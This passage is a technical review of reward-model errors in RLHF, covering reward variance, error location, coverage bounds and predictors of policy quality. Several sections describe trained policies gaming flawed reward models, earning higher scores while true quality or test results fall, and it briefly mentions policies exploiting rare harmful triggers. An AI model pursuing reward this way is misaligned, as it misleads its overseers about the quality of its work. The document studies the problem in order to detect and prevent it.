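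In one dataset, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The starting model followed one instruction much more often than the other. With partial credit, it learned only the easier one. With all-or-nothing rewards, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. Each training step used 1,536 responses. If one response in 10,000 is fully correct, only about one step in seven contains any success to learn from, so luck early in training matters. When the starting model followed both instructions about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Llama and OLMo models gave similar results.

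With partial credit, the model also quickly learned both instructions in some pairs where it began much better at one than the other. One such pair was starting with a verb and listing the multiples of 7 between 10 and 50. All-or-nothing rewards sometimes worked on these pairs too, but sometimes failed completely, usually when the starting model almost never followed both instructions at once.

A simple calculation suggests why the cases differ. Suppose the policy has a separate parameter for each instruction and follows them independently, with probabilities q₁ and q₂. The gradient for the second parameter is

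partial credit: ½ · q₂(1 − q₂)

all-or-nothing: q₁ · q₂(1 − q₂).

Under these assumptions, partial credit never causes a stall, because progress on one instruction doesn't slow progress on the other. Partial credit is even the faster method while q₁ is below one half. A stall requires half-right and fully right answers to compete. The alphabet rule plausibly makes them compete, because it determines the first letter of every word, including the opening verb.

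Research is similarly mixed on programming tasks, where partial credit usually means the share of tests passed. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), partial credit sped up early learning but didn't raise the final level. It slightly improved the success rate of single attempts but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that counting all tests equally biases training and proposes weighting them differently. If most tests are easy, a program can earn most of the reward without handling the hard cases.

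Switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing rewards during training may combine the advantages of both. Shang and colleagues cite a study of policies that almost never succeeded at the start, in which this switch beat using all-or-nothing rewards throughout. Rewarding half-right answers is useful while they help the policy reach fully correct ones, but the policy can get stuck on them if they are still rewarded once it produces them reliably.

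### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still train a policy poorly. Razin and colleagues attribute this to low reward variance, where reward variance is the spread of scores over the responses the current policy tends to produce. The policy gradient equals the covariance between the score and ∇log π, so if all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero and training makes little progress.

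They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. This holds for the true reward as well as for the score, with or without a KL penalty, and for any language model that writes one token at a time. A small gradient at the start doesn't prove slow training by itself, because the gradient could grow quickly. The proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too.

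Because of the exponent, the minimum time rises slowly as the variance falls. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time by only a factor of 10. The bound also contains a factor of 1/(8L²), where L is the maximum length in tokens. At 512 tokens, this factor is about one in two million, so the theorem gives the direction of the effect but can't be used to predict how long a training run will take.

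Even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee any minimum reward variance, because a reward model can rank all the likely responses correctly while scoring them within a thousandth of a point of each other. Razin and colleagues use this to prove a separation theorem for policies with one logit per response. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in true reward. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair incorrectly but produces the same gain in a time proportional to 1/π(y), where π(y) is the starting policy's probability of y, a single good response that this model scores far above everything else. With 100 possible responses, this faster model's accuracy can be as low as 2%. Some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly at almost any level of accuracy, so the theorem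 doesn't imply that accuracy itself slows training.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the existing reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
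|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For about the first two passes over the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models raised true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

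These correlations come from very few reward models. Among the five learned models in the table, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses fall together from row to row, so these five can't show which of the two matters. The evidence that variance matters separately comes from the true reward and its compressed copy. Training with either one starts slowly, which shows convincingly that accuracy isn't enough, but a developer is unlikely to encounter a perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores.

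The advantage of the learned models was also temporary. With longer training, the true reward of policies trained on them levelled off sooner than that of policies trained directly on the true reward, and sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance but also amplifies the sampling noise in the gradient, and in preliminary experiments it didn't change the pattern. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to rewards that take only a few values, reports faster convergence, and attributes it to the higher variance. That explanation is doubtful, because fresh noise that is independent of the response doesn't change the expected gradient. Razin and colleagues' theorem therefore can't explain the speed-up, though extra exploration might.

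Reward variance at the start of training doesn't explain the helpful errors described above either. In the five-response example, the initial variance is 0.82 with the true reward and only 0.19 when the mediocre response is scored −1, yet the policy learns far faster with the second reward. Shang and colleagues point out that the true reward's variance falls sharply later in training. When the policy writes the mediocre response 99% of the time and the best one 1%, the variance is 0.0004.

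### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on what the policy writes, so the same reward model can train one policy well and another poorly. Razin and colleagues prove this with two good responses, a and b. One reward model gives a high score only to a, and the other only to b. A policy that often writes a and almost never b learns quickly from the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The reverse holds for a policy that often writes b and almost never a. The two policies can start with the same true reward.

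They also trained several Pythia and Llama policies of up to about 3 billion parameters on four public reward models of up to 8 billion. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but its low accuracy kept those gains from carrying over to true reward.

Shang and colleagues found a more drastic example among the 13 reward models they tested. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. It raised true reward more than any of the other 12 for an OLMo policy with 1 billion parameters, but gave the smallest gain for Llama-3.2-3B. It lowered true reward by about 1.9 points for Llama-3.2-1B and 1.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, while every other reward model raised it for both. Low variance alone can't explain these losses, since a flat reward would leave a policy roughly where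 it started. More likely, the two damaged policies found high-scoring bad responses that the other policies seldom write. A benchmark that assigns each reward model one score can't reflect such differences between policies. Shang and colleagues use their classes of error to build an accuracy measure that takes the policy into account.

### Are errors on rare responses dangerous or harmless?

Coverage theory and the analysis of training seem to conflict on rare responses. The coverage bounds are worst when the reward model's errors fall on responses that the reference policy hardly ever generates, while Shang and colleagues class such errors as benign. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) takes the first view, that a reward model has to be reliable wherever optimization will search for responses.

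Coverage bounds describe the policy that optimization may eventually reach, while the result on improbable responses describes the policy at time T. The latter requires that those responses have a starting probability that shrinks exponentially with T.

Model A from the three-response example shows both, since its only error is to score the rare, worthless y₃ above the good y₂. At the start of training, the logit of y₂ rises about five times as fast as that of y₃, because y₂ is nine times as common. By t = 30, the policy writes y₂ about two thirds of the time, and its true reward has risen from 0.52 to 0.69. True reward stays between roughly 0.77 and 0.79 from about t = 100 to t = 600. Around t = 700, the policy switches to y₃ within a hundred time units, and true reward falls towards zero.

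Over the same period, a policy trained on model C settles on y₁, with a true reward of 0.5. A developer who stops at t = 300 should therefore prefer A, and one who trains to the end should prefer C. The first developer would get no warning from the average score, which stays close to 0.8 throughout the stall.

The theorem on improbable responses guarantees much less than this. For model A and a distance of 0.1, its condition holds only until T = 0.3. The collapse is delayed by y₂, which gains probability first and holds it, just as a mediocre response delays a good one. If model A had scored y₂ at only 0.5, the same as y₁, then y₃ would have taken over soon after t = 100. A stall can therefore protect a policy from a reward model's worst error, but only while the policy has a decent response to stall on.

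For short training runs, the dynamic analysis is the better guide. Errors on common responses and reward variance matter most, and an error on an isolated rare response will probably have no effect. This is consistent with experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which policies mostly lost rare harmful triggers before learning to exploit them. But if rare and common responses share an error, training on the common ones can move the policy towards the rare ones.

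Coverage is the safer guide for long runs, because responses that were rare at the start may become common as the policy changes, and the theorem no longer applies past its time limit. Coverage is also safer for any method that reaches or closely approximates the exact solution with a KL penalty, since that solution multiplies a response's probability by exp(r̂/β) however rare the response was. Nobody can reliably predict when a run will stop counting as short, so fresh human grades remain necessary.

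With best-of-N, exposure to a rare error depends only on N, since there is no training period during which the error could stay harmless. The helpful errors also lose their benefit, because Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, whatever its variance. In the five-response example, scoring the mediocre response −1 makes policy gradient training enormously faster. With best-of-10 and ties broken at random, the same error lowers the expected true reward from 0.88 to 0.37. About 60% of the time, the ten draws don't include the best response, and the choice is then random because the mediocre response has the same score as the bad ones.

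## Does error structure predict the trained policy better than average accuracy does?

Measures of error structure have sometimes predicted the trained policy better than average accuracy has, but none has done so reliably. The clearest improvement so far comes from testing a reward model on the kind of prompts the policy will face. Most comparisons use so few reward models that a single unusual one can determine the result.

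### Explaining a policy and predicting it

The reward model's error on the trained policy's own responses explains that policy's true reward almost by definition. Since r* = r̂ − e,

gain in true reward = gain in score − (E_π̂[e] − E_ref[e]).

If training raises the average score by 2 points and the true reward by only 0.5, the average error must have grown by 1.5 points. This holds for any reward model and training method, so a correlation between this error and the outcome is not very informative.

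A useful predictor has to be available before training, when a developer has only the reward model, the starting policy and some labelled responses. Best-of-N leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, so the developer can run it on a few hundred prompts and ask people to grade the selected responses. Policy gradient training can't be checked this way in advance, because the reward model's errors influence which responses the policy writes later in training.

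Researchers usually test a predictor by computing it for several reward models, training a policy on each one, and comparing the predictor's ranking of the reward models with the ranking of the policies by performance. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

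Wen and colleagues ran the standard test of how well accuracy predicts policy performance on the 90 gold–proxy pairs from their ten reward models. The reward models and the policy all started from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used 2,733 prompts from RewardBench and optimized the policy both by best-of-1,280 sampling and by PPO without a KL penalty.

The outcome was the paper's ratio of gains in gold reward. The paper uses this ratio to estimate regret, but the ratio rises as the policy improves, so a good predictor should correlate positively with it.

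| How well accuracy predicted the outcome | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The last row shows how highly the policy trained on the most accurate reward model ranked. The value would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. Picking one of the nine reward models at random would give 0.31, so picking by accuracy is clearly better than guessing.

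These conditions also favoured accuracy as a predictor. The flipped labels overlapped, so training sets with 10% and 15% of labels flipped differed in only 5% of their labels. The ten reward models therefore differed mainly in how much noise they had learned, which is roughly what accuracy measures.

The PPO results were also unstable. An appendix that compares several KL penalties using the same reward models reports a Spearman correlation of 0.484 with no penalty, instead of 0.610. A moderate penalty raised the correlation to 0.669, but the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.516 to 0.396. If repeating nearly the same experiment can change the correlation by more than 0.1, smaller differences between predictors are weak evidence that one is better.

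Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well when the reward models differed in amount of training data than when they differed in underlying language model. They suggest this is because the models trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy. With public reward models and best-of-32, higher accuracy generally went with better scores on a chat benchmark, but reward models of similar accuracy still gave noticeably different results.

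### Which test responses predict best?

Regret depends on how the reward model misjudges the responses that optimization reaches, so accuracy on some response pairs should predict regret better than accuracy on others. Wen and colleagues tested this by ranking many responses to each prompt by gold reward, then choosing which parts of the ranking the better and worse responses in each test pair came from.

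The most predictive pairs compare a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N, and a top response with a middling one for PPO. The paper attributes this difference to PPO optimizing harder, which moves the policy towards higher-ranked responses, where the reward model has to make finer distinctions. This is the experiment's most direct evidence that where an error occurs matters. However, the researchers tried many combinations of ranks on the same ten reward models, and some combination was bound to come out best. The best-of-N result is also a little surprising, because best-of-1,280 is already strong optimization.

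Coverage theory also suggests testing the reward model on responses from the policy it will train, but the evidence for this improvement is mixed.

| Source of the test responses | Spearman, best-of-N | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original responses | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3 8B, the policy itself | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

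The policy's own responses gave the best prediction for PPO and the worst for best-of-N. Most of the differences are close in size to the variation between repeated samples, about 0.04. The test used responses from the policy before training, so it could not detect errors on responses that become common only during training.

The choice of metric made even less difference. With five responses per prompt instead of two, the Spearman correlation for accuracy rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Other metrics considered the size of score differences, the quality of the top-scoring response, or how well the reward model ordered the best responses, and nearly all had correlations within about 0.02 of accuracy's. The exception was calibration, which compares the reward model's confidence with how often it is right. It hardly predicted anything.

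Random label flips leave little for metrics of error structure to detect, so this result is weak evidence that error structure predicts the policy no better than accuracy does. If no reward model has an unusually large error on top responses, a metric designed to find such errors will rank the models much as accuracy does.

With a fixed number of test responses, it was usually better to have more responses per prompt than more prompts. When the researchers instead fixed the number of human comparisons and simulated inconsistent annotators, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-N, but not significantly for PPO.

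### Can a less accurate reward model train a better policy?

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. The researchers used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models judged relevance, factuality and completeness, and the researchers varied each one's accuracy by stopping its training at different points.

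| Task | Accuracy of the reward models used for training | Accuracy of the reward model used for evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

The best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model in all three tasks. Differences in reward variance might explain part of this, because a policy can learn slowly from an accurate reward model if its rewards vary little. The reward models that trained the best policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality.

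The evidence that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones is weak, though. The evaluators were hardly more accurate than the best reward models, so a policy could score well without giving better answers. The study also compares the single most accurate reward model with many moderately accurate ones. If twenty reward models were equally good for training, the most accurate would produce the top-scoring policy only one time in twenty. The study shows only that the most accurate reward model isn't necessarily the best choice.

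### Leaving out errors that training should ignore

Shang and colleagues turned their theory of harmless errors into a predictor that ignores ranking mistakes among responses scoring below the policy's initial average. This harm-aware accuracy counts a test item as correct if

highest score of any rejected response < max(score of the preferred response, V̄),

where V̄ is the average score of the starting policy's own responses to the prompt, estimated from ten samples. Suppose the preferred response scores 0.2, the rejected one scores 0.4 and V̄ is 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training should make both responses rarer.

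A reward model could get 100% harm-aware accuracy however badly it ranks the test responses. This would happen if it overrated the starting policy's style so much that V̄ exceeded the score of every test response.

The researchers used RLOO to train four small language models with each of 13 public reward models, with three runs per combination. They used ArmoRM as the true reward. They measured both kinds of accuracy on 500 of the training prompts and on prompts from *RewardBench 2*. Their published results give roughly the following Spearman correlations with the gain in true reward.

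| Policy | Accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, *RewardBench 2* prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly a better predictor than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama policies, but made almost no difference for the other two. For Qwen, the 13 reward models ranked in the same order under both measures. This Qwen model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so its own responses probably scored poorly, which would make V̄ so low that the new rule almost never applied.

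With only 13 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. Each accuracy also has a sampling error of about 1.7 percentage points, which is large relative to the standard deviation of 2.5 points across the models.

A developer who chose a reward model by ordinary accuracy would pick Llama-3-OffsetBias for all four policies. The table shows how much of the best available gain in true reward the developer would lose.

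| Policy | Loss when choosing by accuracy | Loss when choosing by harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy ranks the best reward model first for both Llama policies, but by only two prompts out of 500 for the larger policy and four for the smaller. For OLMo, the reward model it ranks first leads by one prompt and is the worse choice.

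A GPT model also compared the trained policies with the starting ones. For Llama 3.2 3B, training on the reward model with the highest ordinary accuracy gave the lowest win rate, 64.6%, and training on the one with the lowest accuracy gave the highest, 76.9%. Choosing the reward model by harm-aware accuracy would have given the second-highest win rate, 73.8%. Each win rate comes from a single training run.

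Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to test responses that the starting policy was likely to write. In their theory, errors on improbable responses matter little, but the weighting didn't consistently help. This was a mild test of the idea, because they used the average probability per token to avoid penalizing long responses. If two 200-token responses average 0.6 and 0.5 per token, the first gets 1.2 times the weight of the second but is about 7 quadrillion times as likely.

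### How much depends on the simulated truth?

Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork V2 family as the true reward. ArmoRM, the previous true reward, became one of the 13 reward models.

| True reward | Spearman, accuracy | Spearman, harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 0.8 | 0.9 |

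The choice of ground-truth reward model made far more difference than the choice of metric. Accuracy was useless for predicting this policy's performance when ArmoRM was the ground truth, but predicted it very well when Skywork was.

Similarity between models of the same family probably explains much of the change. Five of the 13 reward models belong to the Skywork V2 family. The policies trained on these five scored highest when a larger model from that family judged them, and the five were also among the most accurate reward models when measured against its labels. Among the other eight reward models, the correlation between accuracy and the outcome is about 0.5.

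Wen and colleagues found a similar dependence on the gold model. Optimizing against the other reward models caused almost no decline in gold reward when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but optimizing against nearly any of them caused a noticeable decline when it was trained on data with 15% of labels flipped. Studies that use different gold models can therefore reach clear but contradictory results, and neither result is necessarily right about human preferences.

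### Checking the reward model's reasons

A consistent bias can do more damage than its effect on accuracy suggests, so it would help to find one before training. Generative reward models make this easier because they write out an analysis before choosing between two responses. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a correct choice comes with a sound reason.

In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and gives advice in a bulleted list, while the other is cold and clinical. The reward model picks the sympathetic response, but its stated reason is the list. This choice counts as correct under ordinary accuracy, although a policy trained on such judgements could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

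The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each test pair, drawing on human reviews for one of the three benchmarks. Gemini then checked whether each reward model's analysis identified the same decisive differences. The fidelity score is the share of pairs where the reward model chose correctly and gave a matching reason.

Two reward models show why this might matter. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, RRM-32B chose correctly 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%, but their fidelity scores were 30.6% and 44.5%. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of reasoning, coding and general requests. The policy trained with RRM-32B steadily earned more reward, but its test results collapsed.

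Across all the trained policies, fidelity predicted average test performance much better than accuracy did. The paper doesn't state how many reward models the correlations cover, but it describes policies trained with seven and gives final test scores for all of them except the one trained with RRM-32B. The last two columns show the correlations among the other six.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, as published | Fidelity, as published | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
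|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| *RewardBench 2* | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Most of the gap therefore comes from one reward model. Fidelity still predicts better when that model is excluded, but six policies are too few to establish the difference. However, developers want to know when a reward model will ruin a policy, and accuracy gave no sign of it in this case.

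Two of the remaining six reward models had also received extra training to raise their fidelity. They produced the best policy in each size group, which suggests that the extra training helped. But that training also used reference explanations from Gemini, so it may have improved their judgments in ways that the fidelity score measures only indirectly.

Using Gemini for both the reference explanations and the check favours Gemini's own judgements and may fail a reward model that has a valid but different reason. Gemini 3 Pro failed the check on only 1.6% to 5.6% of its correct choices, fewer than any other model. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning can support the same choice, but consider this a minor problem in practice because other strong models also do well. The check also can't be applied directly to an ordinary reward model, which returns only a number.

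### Testing on the right prompts

Average accuracy can predict the trained policy's performance well if the test prompts resemble the policy's eventual task. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, each with one culturally appropriate response and three flawed ones. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each of 17 reward models, then tested the resulting policies on three sets of cultural questions.

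Accuracy on CARB explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' test results. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a translated benchmark of general ability, explained less than 10%, and the relationship was not statistically significant. In a separate test with 20 reward models and best-of-16 sampling, accuracy on CARB again correlated strongly with the outcome, while accuracy on M-RewardBench correlated weakly.

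This is good evidence that accuracy on relevant prompts can help predict the trained policy, even with policy gradient training. CARB doesn't measure the size or pattern of the errors. However, GPT-4o helped write and translate CARB's prompts and also graded the policies' answers on two of the three test sets, so its preferences may have affected both and raised the correlation.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for a benchmark of personal preferences. Each test pair contains two competent answers to a user's question, only one of which meets that user's particular needs. Accuracy on these pairs correlated better with the results of best-of-N and PPO than accuracy on earlier benchmarks did. The researchers also graded the policies on whether they met users' needs, so the benchmark and the outcome measured nearly the same thing.

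Experiments with more general prompts support the same conclusion, though less strongly. In Shang and colleagues' results, accuracy on the training prompts was a poor predictor, and accuracy on *RewardBench 2* was a worse one for all four policies. For OLMo, the reward models' order on that benchmark was almost the reverse of their order of usefulness, with a correlation of −0.9. Nobody has explained this result, since irrelevant prompts would only explain a correlation near zero.

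Wen and colleagues found that paraphrasing the test prompts weakened the correlation between accuracy and outcome for PPO but had less effect for best-of-N. For best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, while accuracy on any other category correlated at no more than 0.34. For PPO, accuracy on mathematics correlated at only 0.15 with the mathematics outcome. This may be because PPO trains one policy on all the prompts, so errors on one kind of prompt can change responses to another.

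Part of the disagreement between studies is statistical, because accuracy predicts the outcome better when the reward models differ widely in quality. If the correlation is 0.8 among reward models whose accuracies have a standard deviation of ten points, the same relationship would produce a correlation of only 0.37 in a group with a standard deviation of three points. Accuracy would vary less, while the other influences on the outcome would be as large as before. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose reward models with varied benchmark scores. Developers choosing among the best available reward models face the narrower range, where a small gap in accuracy can accompany a clear difference in behaviour, as in the Nemotron experiments on response length.

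### Would the worst score be a better guide than the average?

A reward model can have high average accuracy and still have a serious weakness on one kind of prompt, which a policy could exploit. One remedy is to judge the model by its lowest accuracy across several test sets instead of its average.

Among the 13 reward models that Shang and colleagues tested, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward badly damaged two of the four policies. It ranked 82.8% of the training pairs correctly but chose the best response for only 46.7% of the *RewardBench 2* prompts. RM-Gemma-2B did even worse on that benchmark, at 38.7%, but it was among the three best reward models for three of the four policies. A developer who judged each reward model by its worst score would have avoided the harmful model but also rejected a very useful one.

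This is only a rough test, since it uses just two test sets and choosing among four responses is harder than choosing between two. With many small categories, the lowest score would often come from the category with the unluckiest sample.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

*RewardBench 2* reports that its accuracy scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results but are only a helpful signal for PPO. For RLHF, it recommends a reward model built from the same model family as the policy, because performance can otherwise drop significantly.

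The benchmark includes one direct measure of error size, a set of questions with several equally good answers. For example, a policy asked to name a colour of the rainbow can answer "red" or "green". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones. Ordinary accuracy would not detect a large, arbitrary preference for "red", though training could make the policy favour that answer. These questions make up one of six categories, so they have limited effect on the overall score.

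The results from Shang and colleagues do not support the advice about families. Six of their 13 reward models are from Skywork V2; two of these use Llama and four use Qwen. The table shows the average gain in true reward.

| Policy | Llama-based reward models | Qwen-based reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Reward models from the same family as the policy had no visible advantage. However, the reward models also differ in size, and harder training might show an effect that these short runs did not. InternLM2 had opposite effects on different policies, which is better evidence that the choice of policy matters.

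### Could coverage serve as a predictor?

None of the predictors compared above is a measured coverage or concentrability coefficient, although much of the theory is about them. The coverage coefficient is hard to use as a predictor partly because it depends on the trained policy, which doesn't exist before training. For best-of-N, the coefficient is at most N for every reward model, so this bound can't help a developer choose between reward models.

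Training with a KL penalty offers a way around this, because the formula for the optimal policy is known. Substituting that formula into the definition of the coverage coefficient gives, for a single prompt,

C(π̂) = E_ref[exp(2r̂/β)] / (E_ref[exp(r̂/β)])².

A developer could estimate this coefficient before training by scoring a sample of the reference policy's responses. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the coefficient is exp(s²/β²), which is about 2.7 when s equals β and about 55 when s is twice β.

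This number describes how far the policy would move, but not whether it would move in a good direction. Two reward models with the same spread of scores get the same coefficient, even if one of them overrates only bad responses. To predict the outcome, the developer also needs labels. If r* is known for the sampled responses, the expected true reward of the optimal policy is

E_ref[exp(r̂/β) · r*] / E_ref[exp(r̂/β)].

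This estimate uses the location, sign and size of every error in the sample. Unlike accuracy, it also depends on how strongly the developer intends to optimize. But a few responses with very high scores can receive most of the weight. As a rule of thumb, n labelled responses are only about as informative as n/C(π̂) responses from the optimized policy, so when C(π̂) is 100, a thousand labels are about as informative as ten. The estimate also misses errors that never appear in the sample. Real training stops short of the optimal policy, so the estimate could be wrong even with unlimited labels.
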